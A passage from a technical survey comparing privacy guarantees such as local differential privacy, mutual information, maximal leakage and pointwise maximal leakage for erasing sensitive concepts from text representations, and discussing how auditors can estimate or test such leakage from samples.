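Channel A meets this bound exactly. It satisfies (0, 0.01)-LDP because the two values of S give different outputs only 1% of the time. The bound is 0.01 × 0.693 = 0.0069 nats, which is the true leakage. A small δ therefore permits the complete disclosures that ε-LDP rules out.

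The bound can be much higher than the actual mutual information when the noise is Gaussian. For a coordinate between −1 and 1, a standard formula for (0.2, 0.00001)-LDP gives noise with a standard deviation of about 48. If S determines whether the coordinate is −1 or 1, this noise leaves only about 0.0002 nats of information about S, but the bound of Asoodeh and colleagues is 0.126.

### Mutual information as a form of differential privacy

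Cuff and Yu also ask whether a designer could use mutual information to define differential privacy in the first place. Their condition, mutual-information differential privacy, requires that

I(X_i; Y | all other records) ≤ ε

for every record X_i and every distribution of the dataset. Conditioning on the other records makes explicit an assumption hidden in the usual definition, that the adversary may already know every record except one. Taking the worst distribution removes the dependence on the prior. When the dataset has a single record, as in the local setting, the condition limits the channel's capacity.

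This condition is weaker than pure differential privacy and stronger than approximate differential privacy. Pure ε-DP implies it by the same argument as above. If the mutual information is at most ε, then the total variation distance between the outputs for neighbouring datasets is at most √(2ε), which gives approximate privacy with δ = √(2ε) and no multiplicative factor.

For a binary concept, we can use the exact version of this second step, which is to find the symmetric channel whose capacity equals the bound and compute its total variation. A capacity of 0.0050 nats corresponds to a flip probability of 0.45, so total variation is at most 0.1 and no classifier can exceed a balanced accuracy of 55%. This result requires the bound to hold for the worst prior. If it holds only for the actual prior, a rare group may be much easier to identify.

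Approximate privacy implies a bound on mutual information only if either the record or the output has a limited number of values. Cuff and Yu show this using a mechanism like channel A, which reveals the record with probability δ. If the record has N equally likely values, the mechanism leaks δ log N, which grows without limit as N increases. With δ = 0.01, the leak is 0.018 nats for six religious labels, but 123 bits for a vector of 768 coordinates with 16 random bits each.

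For any number of values up to N, Cuff and Yu bound the leakage by 2h(δ) + 2δ log(N + 1), where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. The two conditions are therefore equivalent for a fixed N, but the bound is a weak guarantee of erasure. For a binary concept and δ = 0.01, it is 0.134 nats, about 19 times the bound of Asoodeh and colleagues.

No positive bound on mutual information guarantees pure differential privacy. Alvim and colleagues give two reasons, one of which is that mutual information is an average, so rare inputs barely affect it. Suppose one person in a thousand has S = 1 and always gets the output 1, while everyone else gets 1 or 2 with equal probability. The mutual information is only 0.0007 nats, but pure differential privacy fails for every finite ε because the output 2 rules out S = 1.

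Using the worst prior resolves the problem in this example, but Alvim and colleagues give another in which even the capacity is small. Suppose there are 100 possible secrets and 100 outputs, and each secret produces every output except its own with equal probability. The capacity is log(100/99), about 0.010 nats, and it approaches zero as the number of secrets grows. But each output rules out one secret with certainty, so ε is infinite. If a concept has only two values, ruling out one reveals the other, as on channel A.

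Mutual-information privacy also protects groups of records less reliably than pure ε-DP, which limits leakage about a whole dataset of n records to nε. Cuff and Yu describe a mechanism for two real-valued records that, if the records are equal, publishes their value with small probability. An adversary who knows one record learns little about the other, since the output at most reveals whether they match. But an adversary who knows only that the records are equal can learn their value with unlimited precision.

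### When records are correlated

Even pure central differential privacy can fail to hide a person's data if other records contain the same information. Cuff and Yu consider a dataset in which every record is a copy of the same fair coin flip. The curator publishes the average with Laplace noise of scale 1/(nε), which satisfies ε-DP. For large n, the noise is negligible and anyone can infer the flip from the published average, so the output reveals nearly one bit about every record. The conditional mutual information between the output and any one record, given the others, is still zero because an adversary who knows the other records already knows that one.

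Saeidian and colleagues recount a less extreme example. A medical database contains 10,000 cancer patients if Bob's sensitive attribute is 1, 20,000 if it is 2, and so on. A curator can publish this count with 0.1-DP by adding Laplace noise of scale 10. Anyone who divides the published count by 10,000 and rounds will almost always get Bob's attribute.

Pointwise maximal leakage can be used to measure how differential privacy fails when records are correlated. If the records are independent, ε-DP is equivalent to requiring that no output leaks more than ε about any single record, whatever the distribution of each record. If the records are correlated, a mechanism that satisfies ε-DP can leak almost as much about a record as publishing it would, no matter how small ε is.

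The proof by Saeidian and colleagues uses a dataset of n bits. The first bit is 0 with probability α. With probability η, all the others are copies of it, and otherwise they are nearly random. The curator publishes the share of ones with Laplace noise added. With 201 records, ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 and η = ½, an output of zero or less raises the probability that the first bit is 0 from 10% to 99.95%. Such an output occurs about a quarter of the time when the first bit is 0. They show that the result holds even if η shrinks as the dataset grows, provided it shrinks no faster than a power of n.

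This matters for a curator who publishes statistics when relatives or members of a small community share a concept value. Local privacy has a similar weakness when one person releases several texts, because each text has its own noise but the author's gender is the same in all of them. Cuff and Yu show that the total mutual information from separate releases of the same data is at most the sum of the amounts from each release, as with maximal leakage. The bounds of Duchi and colleagues also cover different inputs that share a hidden value.

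Suppose every text reveals its author's gender, and the encoder passes that information through channel B. An adversary with one vector can guess the gender correctly 55% of the time, and a majority vote over 100 vectors from the same author is right about 84% of the time. The combined ε for those 100 vectors is 20, which is too large to usefully limit accuracy. But the mutual information bounds add up to 0.50 nats, out of a possible 0.69.

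## Are worst-case guarantees stronger than a mutual information bound?

Every worst-case guarantee described so far implies a bound on mutual information, but none of them follows from that bound. For a concept with two equally common values, a small enough mutual information limits how well anyone can guess the concept, though a few outputs can still reveal it completely.

### The order of the guarantees

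The guarantees form a chain if we state each one for the same concept S and the same released representation Z. In this table, p is the probability of the rarest concept value.

| Guarantee about S | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| ε-LDP | LIP with parameter log[p + (1 − p)e^ε], and a PML of at most −log[p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)] |
| ε-LIP | A PML of at most ε, and 2ε-LDP |
| A PML of at most ε at every output | Maximal leakage of at most ε |
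| Maximal leakage of at most ε | Mutual information of at most ε |

The constants in the first row follow from P(z) being an average over the concept groups. Suppose group s produces z most often. Under ε-LDP, every other group produces z at least e^(−ε) times as often, and s has weight at least p in the average. P(z) is therefore at least p + (1 − p)e^(−ε) times P(z|s), which limits the lift. The same argument, starting from the group that produces z least often, gives the constant for LIP. For channel B, where ε is 0.20 and p is ½, the formulas give 0.095 for PML and 0.105 for LIP, which match the true values.

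LIP implies LDP because the lifts at a given output z all have the same denominator, P(z). Dividing one lift by another cancels P(z) and leaves the ratio that LDP limits. Each lift is between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so this ratio is at most e^(2ε).

PML bounds maximal leakage, L, because e^L is the average, over outputs, of the largest lift at each output, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Mutual information is the average log lift. Replacing every lift with the largest one at the same output cannot lower this average. The new average is at most the log of the average largest lift, which is L, so mutual information is also at most L.

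Zarrabian and colleagues prove much of this chain in one proposition about asymmetric LIP, which limits rises by ε_u and falls by ε_l. The limit on rises is enough to bound the averaged measures. Mutual information is at most ε_u, and Sibson's mutual information, a family of measures indexed by α, is at most αε_u/(α − 1). At α = ∞, this family gives maximal leakage, so L is also at most ε_u. With both limits, S satisfies LDP with parameter ε_l + ε_u.

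The same ε can leave very different amounts of information about S, depending on which measure in the chain it bounds. If S is a fair coin and the mechanism flips it at random, 0.1-LDP requires a flip probability of 47.5%, which leaves 0.0012 nats. A PML bound of 0.1 allows a flip probability of 44.7%, which leaves 0.0055 nats.

LDP is stronger than PML because it covers every prior. Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues (2024) explain in *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* that a mechanism satisfies ε-LDP exactly when it satisfies ε-PML for every prior that gives each value some probability. If almost everyone has the value s′, P(z) is almost equal to P(z|s′), so the largest lift at z approaches the largest ratio P(z|s)/P(z|s′). Channel B has a PML of 0.095 when S is a fair coin and 0.179 when 10% of people have S = 1. As that share shrinks towards zero, the PML approaches 0.20, the channel's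 ε for LDP.

Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026), in *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy*, study a guarantee between the two. It requires a PML of at most ε for every prior in which no value is rarer than c. With n values, the total variation between any two groups is then at most

(e^ε − 1)/[1 + e^ε(1 − nc)],

or 1 if that is smaller. For channel B and c = 10%, ε is 0.179 and the formula gives 0.10, the true total variation. A designer can therefore use this guarantee without knowing the exact size of each group, as long as none makes up less than a tenth of the population.

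### Where the reverse implications fail

Issa and colleagues show that no constant multiple of mutual information is an upper bound on maximal leakage. If a channel flips a fair bit with probability ½ − δ, its maximal leakage is log(1 + 2δ), which is about 2δ for small δ, while its mutual information is about 2δ². The ratio of leakage to mutual information is about 1/δ. It is 19 for channel B, where the flip probability is 45%, and 99 when the flip probability is 49%, and it grows without limit as the flip probability approaches one half.

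A bound on maximal leakage does not limit PML. Making channel A's disclosures rare enough brings its maximal leakage as close to zero as we like, but each disclosure still has a PML of log 2.

Grosse and colleagues give an example in which PML is small but LDP fails. A secret has four possible values, and a mechanism has four possible outputs. Each value never produces one of the outputs, a different one for each value, and produces each of the other three with probability ⅓. If the values are equally likely, each output rules out one value and leaves the other three equally likely. Mutual information, maximal leakage and PML are then all log(4/3), or 0.288 nats. No finite ε satisfies LDP or LIP for this mechanism, or for one that publishes the secret.

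Allowing a failure probability δ below ⅓ does not give a finite ε here, because each value produces some output a third of the time that another value never produces. Once δ reaches ⅓, ε can drop to 0. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) reports the same drop to ε = 0 for other mechanisms that have no finite ε.

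(This example also exposes an error in the proposition of Zarrabian and colleagues. They limit the average total variation between P(S|z) and P(S) to ½(e^(ε_u) − 1), which is 0.167 here, but the true value is 0.25. Replacing the zeros with tiny probabilities makes ε_l finite and barely changes these numbers. The proof assumes that no lift is further below 1 than the largest is above it. Dropping the ½ gives a valid bound.)

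PML concerns an adversary who wants to guess correctly, so it misses outputs that rule out values of the secret. Saeidian and colleagues define a counterpart, pointwise maximal cost, for an adversary who wants to avoid a wrong guess. It is the log of the largest factor by which an output can reduce the probability of a wrong guess, for any target that depends on the secret. This equals the log of the largest value of P(s)/P(s|z), so bounding it is the same as imposing the lower bound in LIP. A mechanism satisfies LDP for some finite ε exactly when both its PML and its pointwise maximal cost are bounded.

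In the earlier example, where 10% of applicants have a disability, the employer who hires only applicants marked "clear" is an adversary of this kind. Without the mark, an employer who assumed that applicants had no disability would be wrong about 10% of them. Among applicants with the mark, the employer is never wrong, so the ratio of the first error rate to the second is infinite even though the PML is only 0.105.

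The measure can also be infinite when an output reveals very little. If 99.9% of people have S = 0, an output that makes S = 0 certain raises its probability by only 0.1 percentage points. Saeidian and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a measure of leaked information would normally stay finite for a secret with finitely many values.

A PML bound small enough to stop outputs from ruling out any value also limits smaller falls. If every lift is at most e^ε, the values other than s have a combined probability of at most e^ε(1 − P(s)) after the adversary sees z. The lift of s is therefore at least

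[1 − e^ε(1 − P(s))]/P(s).

If 10% of people have a disability, a PML bound of 0.05 means that no output can reduce the probability that a person has one below 5.4%. A bound of 0.10 allows that probability to fall to 0.5%.

When S is binary and balanced, PML bounds below log 2 are equivalent to LIP and LDP bounds with suitably converted parameters. Such a concept therefore has only two kinds of guarantee, those that limit the leakage from every output and those that limit the average leakage.

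### The measures on channels A and B

This table collects the values for the two channels when S is a fair coin.

| Measure | Channel A | Channel B | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.0069 nats | 0.0050 nats | A large average drop in uncertainty |
| Best guessing accuracy | 50.5% | 55% | Many extra correct guesses |
| Maximal leakage | 0.010 nats | 0.095 nats | Many extra correct guesses about some target |
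| Highest PML | 0.693 nats | 0.095 nats | An output that makes some value much more likely |
| Smallest ε for LIP | None | 0.105 | An output that makes some value much more or much less likely |
| Smallest ε for LDP | None | 0.20 | An output that one group produces far more often than another |
| Smallest δ for LDP with ε = log(11/9) | 0.01 | 0 | Frequent outputs that break the limit set by ε |

An employer guessing every applicant's gender would do better with channel B, which adds 50 correct guesses per thousand applicants, compared with 5 for channel A. Maximal leakage ranks the channels by this harm. Someone who would be in danger if their religion became known would be safer with channel B, which never makes anyone more than 55% sure. PML, LIP and LDP rank the channels by this second harm. Mutual information also ranks channel A as worse, but the difference is small and doesn't show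 that some of channel A's outputs reveal S with certainty.

### From mutual information to guessing accuracy

For a balanced binary concept, a bound on mutual information also bounds maximal leakage. Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each group's distribution of Z to the overall distribution. The overall distribution lies halfway between the groups, so its total variation from each group is TV/2, where TV is the total variation between the groups. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least 2(TV/2)², and hence

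TV ≤ √(2·I(S;Z)) and L(S→Z) ≤ log(1 + √(2·I(S;Z))).

If we know only that I(S;Z) is at most 0.0069 nats, then TV is at most 0.118 and maximal leakage is at most 0.111 nats. No classifier can then have an accuracy above (1 + 0.118)/2, or about 56%.

Mutual information is also at most TV · log 2, because the information in an output is a convex function of how sure it makes the adversary. Channels like A, which reveal S outright to a few people, reach this upper limit, while channels like B, which give everyone a slightly biased output, come very close to the lower limit of TV²/2. When mutual information is 0.0069 nats, the adversary's best accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 50.5% to about 56%.

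For a balanced binary concept, maximal leakage and mutual information approach zero together, but at different rates. A maximal leakage of 0.0069 nats caps accuracy at 50.35%. To guarantee the same cap using mutual information, a designer has to prove a bound of about 0.00002 nats.

The conversion weakens when one of the groups is small. If a share p of people have S = 1, the same argument gives

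TV ≤ √(I(S;Z)/[2p(1 − p)]).

At 0.0069 nats, this caps balanced accuracy at 60% when p is 10% and at 80% when p is 1%, but sets no limit when p is 0.1%. The entropy of S is then only 0.0079 nats, so a channel could reveal S to 87% of people and stay within 0.0069 nats. A classifier would then reach a balanced accuracy of 94%. Ordinary accuracy still cannot rise by more than 6 percentage points, but that is not reassuring, because always guessing the majority is already right 99.9% of the time.

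Having many concept values causes a similar problem. If S has n equally likely values, the accuracy q of any classifier satisfies

q log(nq) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − 1/n)] ≤ I(S;Z)

whenever q is above 1/n. The left side is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability q and one that does so with probability 1/n. The bound is exact for a channel that outputs the true value with probability q and otherwise picks a wrong one at random.

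| Equally likely values | Blind guess | Limit if I ≤ 0.0069 | Limit if L ≤ 0.0069 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55.9% | 50.35% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.66% | 0.1007% |

When the concept has a thousand possible values, the bound on mutual information allows the chance of guessing it correctly to rise more than sixfold, while the same bound on maximal leakage limits the rise to 0.7%.

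Cryptographers dealt with the dependence on the prior by using the worst-case prior in their work on the wiretap channel, where an eavesdropper receives a noisier copy of a message than the intended recipient does. In *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel*, Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy (2012) argue that the measure of secrecy then in use was too weak for real applications. They propose two replacements, one based on mutual information and the other on semantic security, which limits how much an adversary can learn about any function of the message. Issa and colleagues describe the first as mutual information maximised over all message distributions.

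*The MAC Resolvability Region, Semantic Security and Its Operational Implications* (2017) explains that requiring mutual information to approach zero for uniformly distributed messages is strictly weaker than semantic security. Semantic security is equivalent to requiring the maximum mutual information over all message distributions to approach zero, and also to making the outputs for any two messages indistinguishable.

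The same remedy works for concepts. If the bound holds for the worst prior, it also holds for a prior that splits the probability equally between any two values, so the total variation between any two groups is at most √(2I), however rare those groups are in reality. Cryptographers can let the leakage shrink towards zero as messages grow longer, so taking the square root weakens their guarantee little, but the loss does not shrink for an eraser that leaks a fixed amount.

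Even a mutual information bound that holds for the worst prior does not limit what a single output can reveal. A channel like A meets any positive bound if it reveals S rarely enough. The bound does limit how often revealing outputs occur. An output that leaves the adversary at least 90% sure of a fair coin carries at least 0.368 nats, so under a bound of 0.0069 nats, at most 1.9% of outputs can do this. Up to 34% can leave the adversary at least 60% sure.

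### Recovering an approximate guarantee

*On Local Mutual-Information Privacy* (Ngo, Östman and Graell i Amat, 2024) shows which approximate guarantees follow from a bound on mutual information. It treats a bound that holds for every prior separately from one that holds only for the actual prior.

A mutual information bound that holds for every prior gives (ε, δ)-LDP. To find δ for a given ε, we can take any two inputs and any event, and treat whether the event occurs as the output of a binary channel that receives one of the two inputs. The capacity of this channel cannot exceed the bound. δ is the largest violation of ε-LDP that such a channel allows, and no smaller value works for every mechanism that meets the bound.

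Channel A has a capacity of 0.0069 nats, for which the formula gives a δ of 0.118 at ε = 0. As ε increases, δ falls towards 0.019 but never below it, because a channel with this capacity could have an output that one input produces 1.9% of the time and another input never produces. Channel A itself needs a δ of only 0.01.

Ngo and colleagues derive an approximate form of LIP for a bound that holds only under the actual prior. It limits P(z|x)/P(z) from above and below, apart from a failure term δ. According to their formula, a bound of μ nats leaves a δ of 1 − e^(−μ) even when ε is very large.

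The proof of this result has a gap that matters for rare values. It applies the bound on the average divergence to each input separately, but an input with probability P(x) can have a divergence as large as μ/P(x). The "clear" marks are a counterexample. They leak 0.011 nats about disability, so the formula gives a δ of about 1.1% for large ε. But 10% of all applicants receive the mark and no disabled applicant does, so δ must be at least 10%. Replacing μ with μ/P(x) gives a δ of 10.5%. For a fair coin and a leak of 0.0069 nats, the corrected formula gives 1.4%.

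Ngo and colleagues also derive a bound in the opposite direction. If a mechanism satisfies (ε, δ(ε))-LDP for every ε above zero, its mutual information in nats is at most

∫ (1 + e^(−ε)) δ(ε) dε,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. For channel B this gives 0.020 nats, the same as Cuff and Yu's bound. For channel A the integral is infinite, because δ stays at 0.01 however large ε becomes.

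They conclude that designers should use mutual information to analyse mechanisms, not as the target to optimise. In their comparison, Gaussian noise with the same mutual information needed a much smaller δ than the general formula allows, and its δ kept falling as ε grew. A mechanism that meets a bound on mutual information may therefore protect people well, but the bound alone does not guarantee that protection.

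Mutual information can nevertheless certify a limit on accuracy with much less noise than the other measures require. Ngo and colleagues prove that if the data and the noise each have limited average squared length, Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction minimizes the mutual information under the worst prior. With d coordinates between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, that mutual information is at most (d/2) log(1 + 1/σ²).

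For 768 coordinates, Gaussian noise with a σ of 277 keeps the mutual information between X and its noisy version to at most 0.0050 nats for every distribution of X. By the data processing inequality, the same limit applies to every concept, so no classifier can exceed a balanced accuracy of 55% on any binary concept. Guaranteeing the same 55% limit through the maximal leakage of X requires a σ of about 6,400, and guaranteeing it through LDP requires Laplace noise with a scale of 7,680. Those guarantees need more noise because they also protect targets with many values and, in the case of LDP, limit what each output can reveal. But even a σ of 277 is far larger than the signal in any coordinate.

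## Which of these guarantees can be checked?

An auditor who buys representations from a company may see only the released vectors Z and the gender S of some of the people behind them, and then has to estimate leakage from these samples. The company's engineer also knows the mechanism, for example that the code clips every coordinate to a fixed range and then adds Gaussian noise, and can use it to calculate some kinds of leakage without any data.

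### What a classifier's score leaves out

The auditor can easily find out how well one particular classifier does. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) bounds the difference between a classifier's accuracy on fresh examples and its true accuracy. By its formula, about 27,000 examples are enough to estimate the true accuracy to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however complicated the classifier is.

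As with any probe, testing on fresh examples does not show how far the trained classifier is from the best possible one. Romanelli and colleagues also bound this gap, but only relative to the best classifier that the learning method can produce.

*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) avoids that restriction by using learning methods whose accuracy approaches the best possible as the training set grows, whatever the distribution. But there can be no general guarantee of how much data this takes. By Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods, including random guessing, predict equally well on outputs absent from the training data when averaged over all possible distributions. For any two methods, there is therefore some system on which the first converges faster and another on which the second does.

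Their experiments show how much the speed can vary. One method counts how often each secret produced each output. The other, nearest neighbour, guesses the secret that produced the most similar output in the training data.

| Test system | Examples needed when counting | Examples needed by nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, similar outputs tend to share a secret | 35,016 | 333 |
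| 100 secrets, 100 outputs, random probabilities | 10,070 | 10,070 |
| 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs, designed so that similarity misleads | 22,908 | 29,863 |

Cherubin and colleagues could tell when these estimates had converged because they had built the systems and knew the correct values. An auditor can see only that an estimate has stopped changing, which also happens when the method has learned all it can but still misses some of the information.

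Mutual information has the same problem. Cherubin and colleagues note that the usual estimates are guaranteed to approach the true value only with unlimited data and a smooth distribution, while newer estimates based on neural networks are lower bounds.

### How many samples does maximal leakage need?

For a secret and an output with finitely many values, Issa and colleagues work out how many samples it takes to estimate maximal leakage to within a nats. Let θ be the probability of the rarest value of the secret. With k outputs, any method needs at least on the order of

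k · log²(1/a) / (θ log k)

samples. (The theorem as printed has θ in the numerator, but the proof puts it in the denominator.) For a secret with |S| values and a failure probability of η, the following number is always enough:

8 · [log(5/η) + k log|S|] / (θ · h(a)), with h(a) = (2 − e^(−a)) log(2 − e^(−a)) + e^(−a) − 1.

For small a, h(a) is about a²/2. If 10% of people have a disability and the eraser has 1,000 possible outputs, the formula requires 12.7 million samples to estimate the leakage about disability to within 0.1 nats with 95% confidence. If only one person in a thousand had a disability, it would require 1.27 billion.

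The rarest value matters so much because maximal leakage ignores how common the values are. Suppose one person in a million has a concept value that always produces a distinctive output, while everyone else gets a blank. The maximal leakage is log 2, as high as if half the population had that value. But a sample of 10,000 people has a 99% chance of containing only blanks. An auditor can't rely on a sample of any finite size unless they can rule out even rarer values.

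The proof of the lower bound uses a similar case. Every common value of the secret produces each of k outputs with probability 1/k. One rare value, which occurs with probability θ, produces only m of those outputs, each with probability at least 1/k. The leakage is then log(2 − m/k), so estimating it amounts to estimating m. This is known to take on the order of k/log k observations of the rare value, and only a fraction θ of the samples provide one.

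A certificate only has to avoid underestimates, which takes far fewer samples. The estimator of Issa and colleagues draws about the same number of samples for each concept value and counts how often each output occurs in each group. It then adds up the largest count for each output, divides by the number of samples per group and takes the logarithm. Random variation tends to inflate the largest counts, so most of the samples in the full formula are there to prevent overestimates. An auditor who can accept overestimates can drop the factor k, which reduces the number of samples in the disability example from 12.7 million to about 97,000.

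This shortcut doesn't help with continuous vectors. If every vector in the sample is different, the largest count for each one is 1. For a binary concept, these counts add up to twice the number of samples per group, so the estimate is always log 2. This is never too low, but it is the same whether the eraser hides everything or nothing.

### Can anyone test for differential privacy?

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, consider a tester who can run a mechanism on any input as often as they like but can't see how it works. The tester must accept a mechanism that is as private as its owner claims and reject one that misses the claimed level by more than α, in each case at least two thirds of the time.

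They prove that no tester can do this for pure differential privacy with any fixed number of runs. Their proof compares two mechanisms that almost always give the same output and very rarely give another one. In the first mechanism, the rare output might have a probability of 1.7 billionths for one input and 2.1 billionths for the other, which satisfies ε-DP with ε = 0.2. In the second, the probabilities are 1.7 billionths and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so ε is 19.8. A million runs on each input would almost certainly produce only the common output, so the tester could not tell the mechanisms apart. For any number of runs, there is a pair of mechanisms with an output too rare to show up.

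A tester can check approximate privacy, which excludes outputs so rare that they would harm hardly anyone, such as one that occurs twice in a billion runs. For a mechanism with k outputs, k/α² runs per input are enough, up to a constant factor, where α is now the acceptable error in δ. With 1,000 outputs and an α of 0.01, this is about 10 million runs. At least on the order of 1/α² runs are necessary, so confirming a δ of 10⁻⁸, which Gilbert and McMillan give as typical, would require about 10¹⁶ runs.

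The test needs fewer runs if the owner supplies a description of the mechanism's output probabilities, even one that the tester doesn't trust. For approximate privacy, the number of runs falls from k/α² to √k/α², or about 300,000 in the same example. Pure privacy also becomes testable if every output has a probability of at least some β > 0. This takes at most on the order of (log k)/(α²β²) runs, so the rarest output still determines how many are needed.

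Gilbert and McMillan also show that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose that r runs per input are enough for a tester. Take any mechanism that the tester should reject, and the two inputs whose output distributions differ most. An adversary who has r outputs from one of these inputs can find out which one as follows:

1. Run the mechanism r times on the first input.
2. Give the tester both batches of outputs, as if they came from a mechanism's two inputs.
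3. If the tester accepts, guess the first input. If it rejects, guess the second.

If both batches came from the first input, they have the same distribution, as they would under a perfectly private mechanism, so the tester will probably accept; if they came from different inputs, it will probably reject. A test that needs only a few runs can therefore exist only if every mechanism it must reject reveals its input within a few runs.

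Local differential privacy for X adds another difficulty because it covers every pair of inputs, and a tester can't try every pair of texts. Testing random pairs can show at most that the guarantee holds for all but a small share of pairs.

### What smoothness restores

*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) proves that an auditor cannot estimate ε, as opposed to testing a claim about it, without assumptions. For any estimator, margin of error and confidence level, there is a mechanism for which the estimate misses by more than that margin too often to meet the confidence level. This holds even for mechanisms with two inputs and two outputs, and even if the decision to stop sampling can depend on the samples already drawn. The reason is again that the largest ratio may occur at an output too rare to appear in the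 samples.

The estimator requires the output to be a number in an interval of width W and its density to be Lipschitz, which means that the density at two points never differs by more than C times the distance between them. The density is then at least 1/W − CW/2 everywhere in the interval. If C is less than 2/W², this bound is positive and rules out very rare regions, where samples could miss a large ratio. For two given inputs, the estimator divides the interval into cells, runs the mechanism equally often on each input, and returns the log of the largest ratio between the two counts in any cell. If the density also changes smoothly with the input, testing all pairs from a grid of inputs gives an estimate for the whole mechanism.

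The method requires many samples even in one dimension. Gorla and colleagues apply it to Laplace noise, truncated to keep the output between 0 and 1. At a scale of 5, the mechanism has an ε of 0.20, the same as channel B, and C is 0.22. To estimate ε for one pair of inputs to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, their formula requires 30 cells and about 20 million samples per input. One of their experiments needed about 1/400 as many samples as the formula required. The assumption also excludes mechanisms with weaker protection. It holds at a scale of 1, where ε is 1.00, but not at a scale of 0.8, where ε is 1.25.

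An auditor may have to take the smoothness on trust. If the estimate contradicts the company's claim, the company was wrong about either ε or the smoothness, but even when the two are consistent, the company may still have hidden a large ratio in a narrow spike. Gorla and colleagues offer a partial check based on the fact that neighbouring cells of a smooth density should have similar counts. It catches clear violations but can miss a density only slightly rougher than the company claims.

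None of this extends easily to representations. Splitting each coordinate of a 768-dimensional vector into just two intervals gives 2⁷⁶⁸ cells, almost all of which would be empty in any sample.

### Erasers with a small number of outputs

A company can make its eraser easier to audit by limiting the number of possible outputs. Suppose the encoder sorts every text into one of 32 cells and releases only the cell's number, or one fixed vector for each cell. A classifier for a binary concept is then a choice of which cells to label S = 1, so there are 2³², or about four billion, possible classifiers.

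Four billion classifiers are few enough to check with one sample. The auditor draws 10,000 new people from each concept group and counts how many fall into each cell. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given classifier's true balanced accuracy exceeds its score on this sample by more than 2.6 percentage points is at most about two in a trillion. Summed over all four billion classifiers, the chance is at most about 1%. So with 99% confidence, no classifier built on these cells has a true balanced accuracy more than 2.6 points above the best score on the sample. The auditor can find that best score by labelling each cell with the group that falls into it more often.

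Unlike a probe's score, this is an upper bound for every classifier. It holds only if the company fixes the cells before the auditor draws the sample, and only for the population that the sample came from. The margin grows with the square root of the number of cells. For 1,000 cells it would be 13 points, and bringing it back to 2.6 points would take about 260,000 people from each group.

The same counts can support guarantees about single outputs, but only if no cell is rare. If a cell contains 300 people from each group, the auditor knows the ratio of the two groups' probabilities to within about 16%. If a cell contains three people from one group and none from the other, the true ratio might be 1 or infinite. An eraser that must satisfy PML, LIP or LDP for the concept should therefore merge its rare cells.

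### Guarantees from an estimated distribution

Sometimes the designer knows the mechanism P(Z|X) but not the joint distribution of S and X. The obvious approach is to estimate that distribution from samples and calculate the leakage as if the estimate were correct. Diaz, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Robustness of Information-Theoretic Privacy Measures and Mechanisms*, work out how far off the result can be. With probability at least 1 − η, the sum of the differences between the estimated and true probabilities is at most

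r = √[(2/n) · (|S|·|X| + log(1/η))],

where n is the number of samples and |S| and |X| are the numbers of values. An adversary's best chance of guessing S then differs from the calculated one by at most r. The maximal leakage L(S→Z) differs by at most 2r divided by the estimated probability of the rarest concept value. (Mutual information falls outside these bounds because the function t log t becomes infinitely steep at zero.)

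Suppose S is binary, X takes 1,000 values and the designer has a million samples. At 99% confidence, r is 0.063, so the adversary's accuracy could be 6.3 percentage points higher than the designer calculated. The error in maximal leakage could be 0.25 nats if the two groups are equally large. If one group is 10% of the population, the error could be 1.27 nats. That bound is useless, because a binary concept can't leak more than 0.693 nats.

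These margins are wide partly because they hold for every mechanism at once. The designer can therefore use the same samples to choose the mechanism and to certify it, even if the mechanism is a neural network trained on them. The 32-cell audit has a smaller margin because it covers only one eraser, which the company has already chosen.

Diaz and colleagues apply their bounds to 5,278 records of criminal defendants, hiding race while releasing age and the number of prior offences. After grouping, race has two values and the released data has nine. If half the records were used to design the mechanism and half to test it, the theorem would guarantee with 90% confidence that the adversary's accuracy on the two halves differs by at most 25 percentage points.

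They suggest two ways to deal with the uncertainty. One is to build in a margin. If the error in the leakage is at most Cr, where C is a known constant, a mechanism that leaks at most ε − Cr under the estimated distribution leaks at most ε under every distribution within a distance r of it. The other is to combine all the values of X that rarely appear in the sample into a single value before applying the mechanism. This leaves fewer probabilities to estimate but reduces utility somewhat.

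Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions*, do the same for pointwise maximal leakage when the secret is the mechanism's own input. They need to estimate only the prior, because the PML of an output z is log[max P(z|x)/P(z)] and the prior affects only the denominator. If the estimated and true priors differ by a total of β, then P(z) can be lower than calculated by at most β/2 times the largest P(z|x). A mechanism that satisfies ε-PML under the estimated prior therefore satisfies ε′-PML under the true one, with

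ε′ = ε − log(1 − βe^ε/2).

When the input has N values and the designer has m samples, β is at most √[(2/m) · (log(2^N − 2) + log(1/δ))] with probability at least 1 − δ.

For small ε, Grosse and colleagues give a sharper formula that also uses the probability of the rarest value. Suppose that exactly half of the 10,000 people in a survey have S = 1, and that S itself passes through channel B. The estimated PML is log 1.1, or 0.0953 nats. Allowing for a one-in-a-million chance that the survey was misleading raises the bound only to 0.1007 nats.

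The uncertainty about the prior requires little extra noise in this case. If the input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, Laplace noise of scale 10.0 keeps the PML at or below 0.095. If the designer knows the prior only from that survey, the scale has to be 10.6. Requiring the bound for every possible prior, which is the same as LDP, would raise the scale to 21.0.

Grosse and colleagues describe the result as (ε′, δ)-PML, but they use δ unusually, to mean the chance that the survey was unrepresentative. If it was, the leakage may exceed ε′ at many or even all outputs, rather than at a share δ of them.

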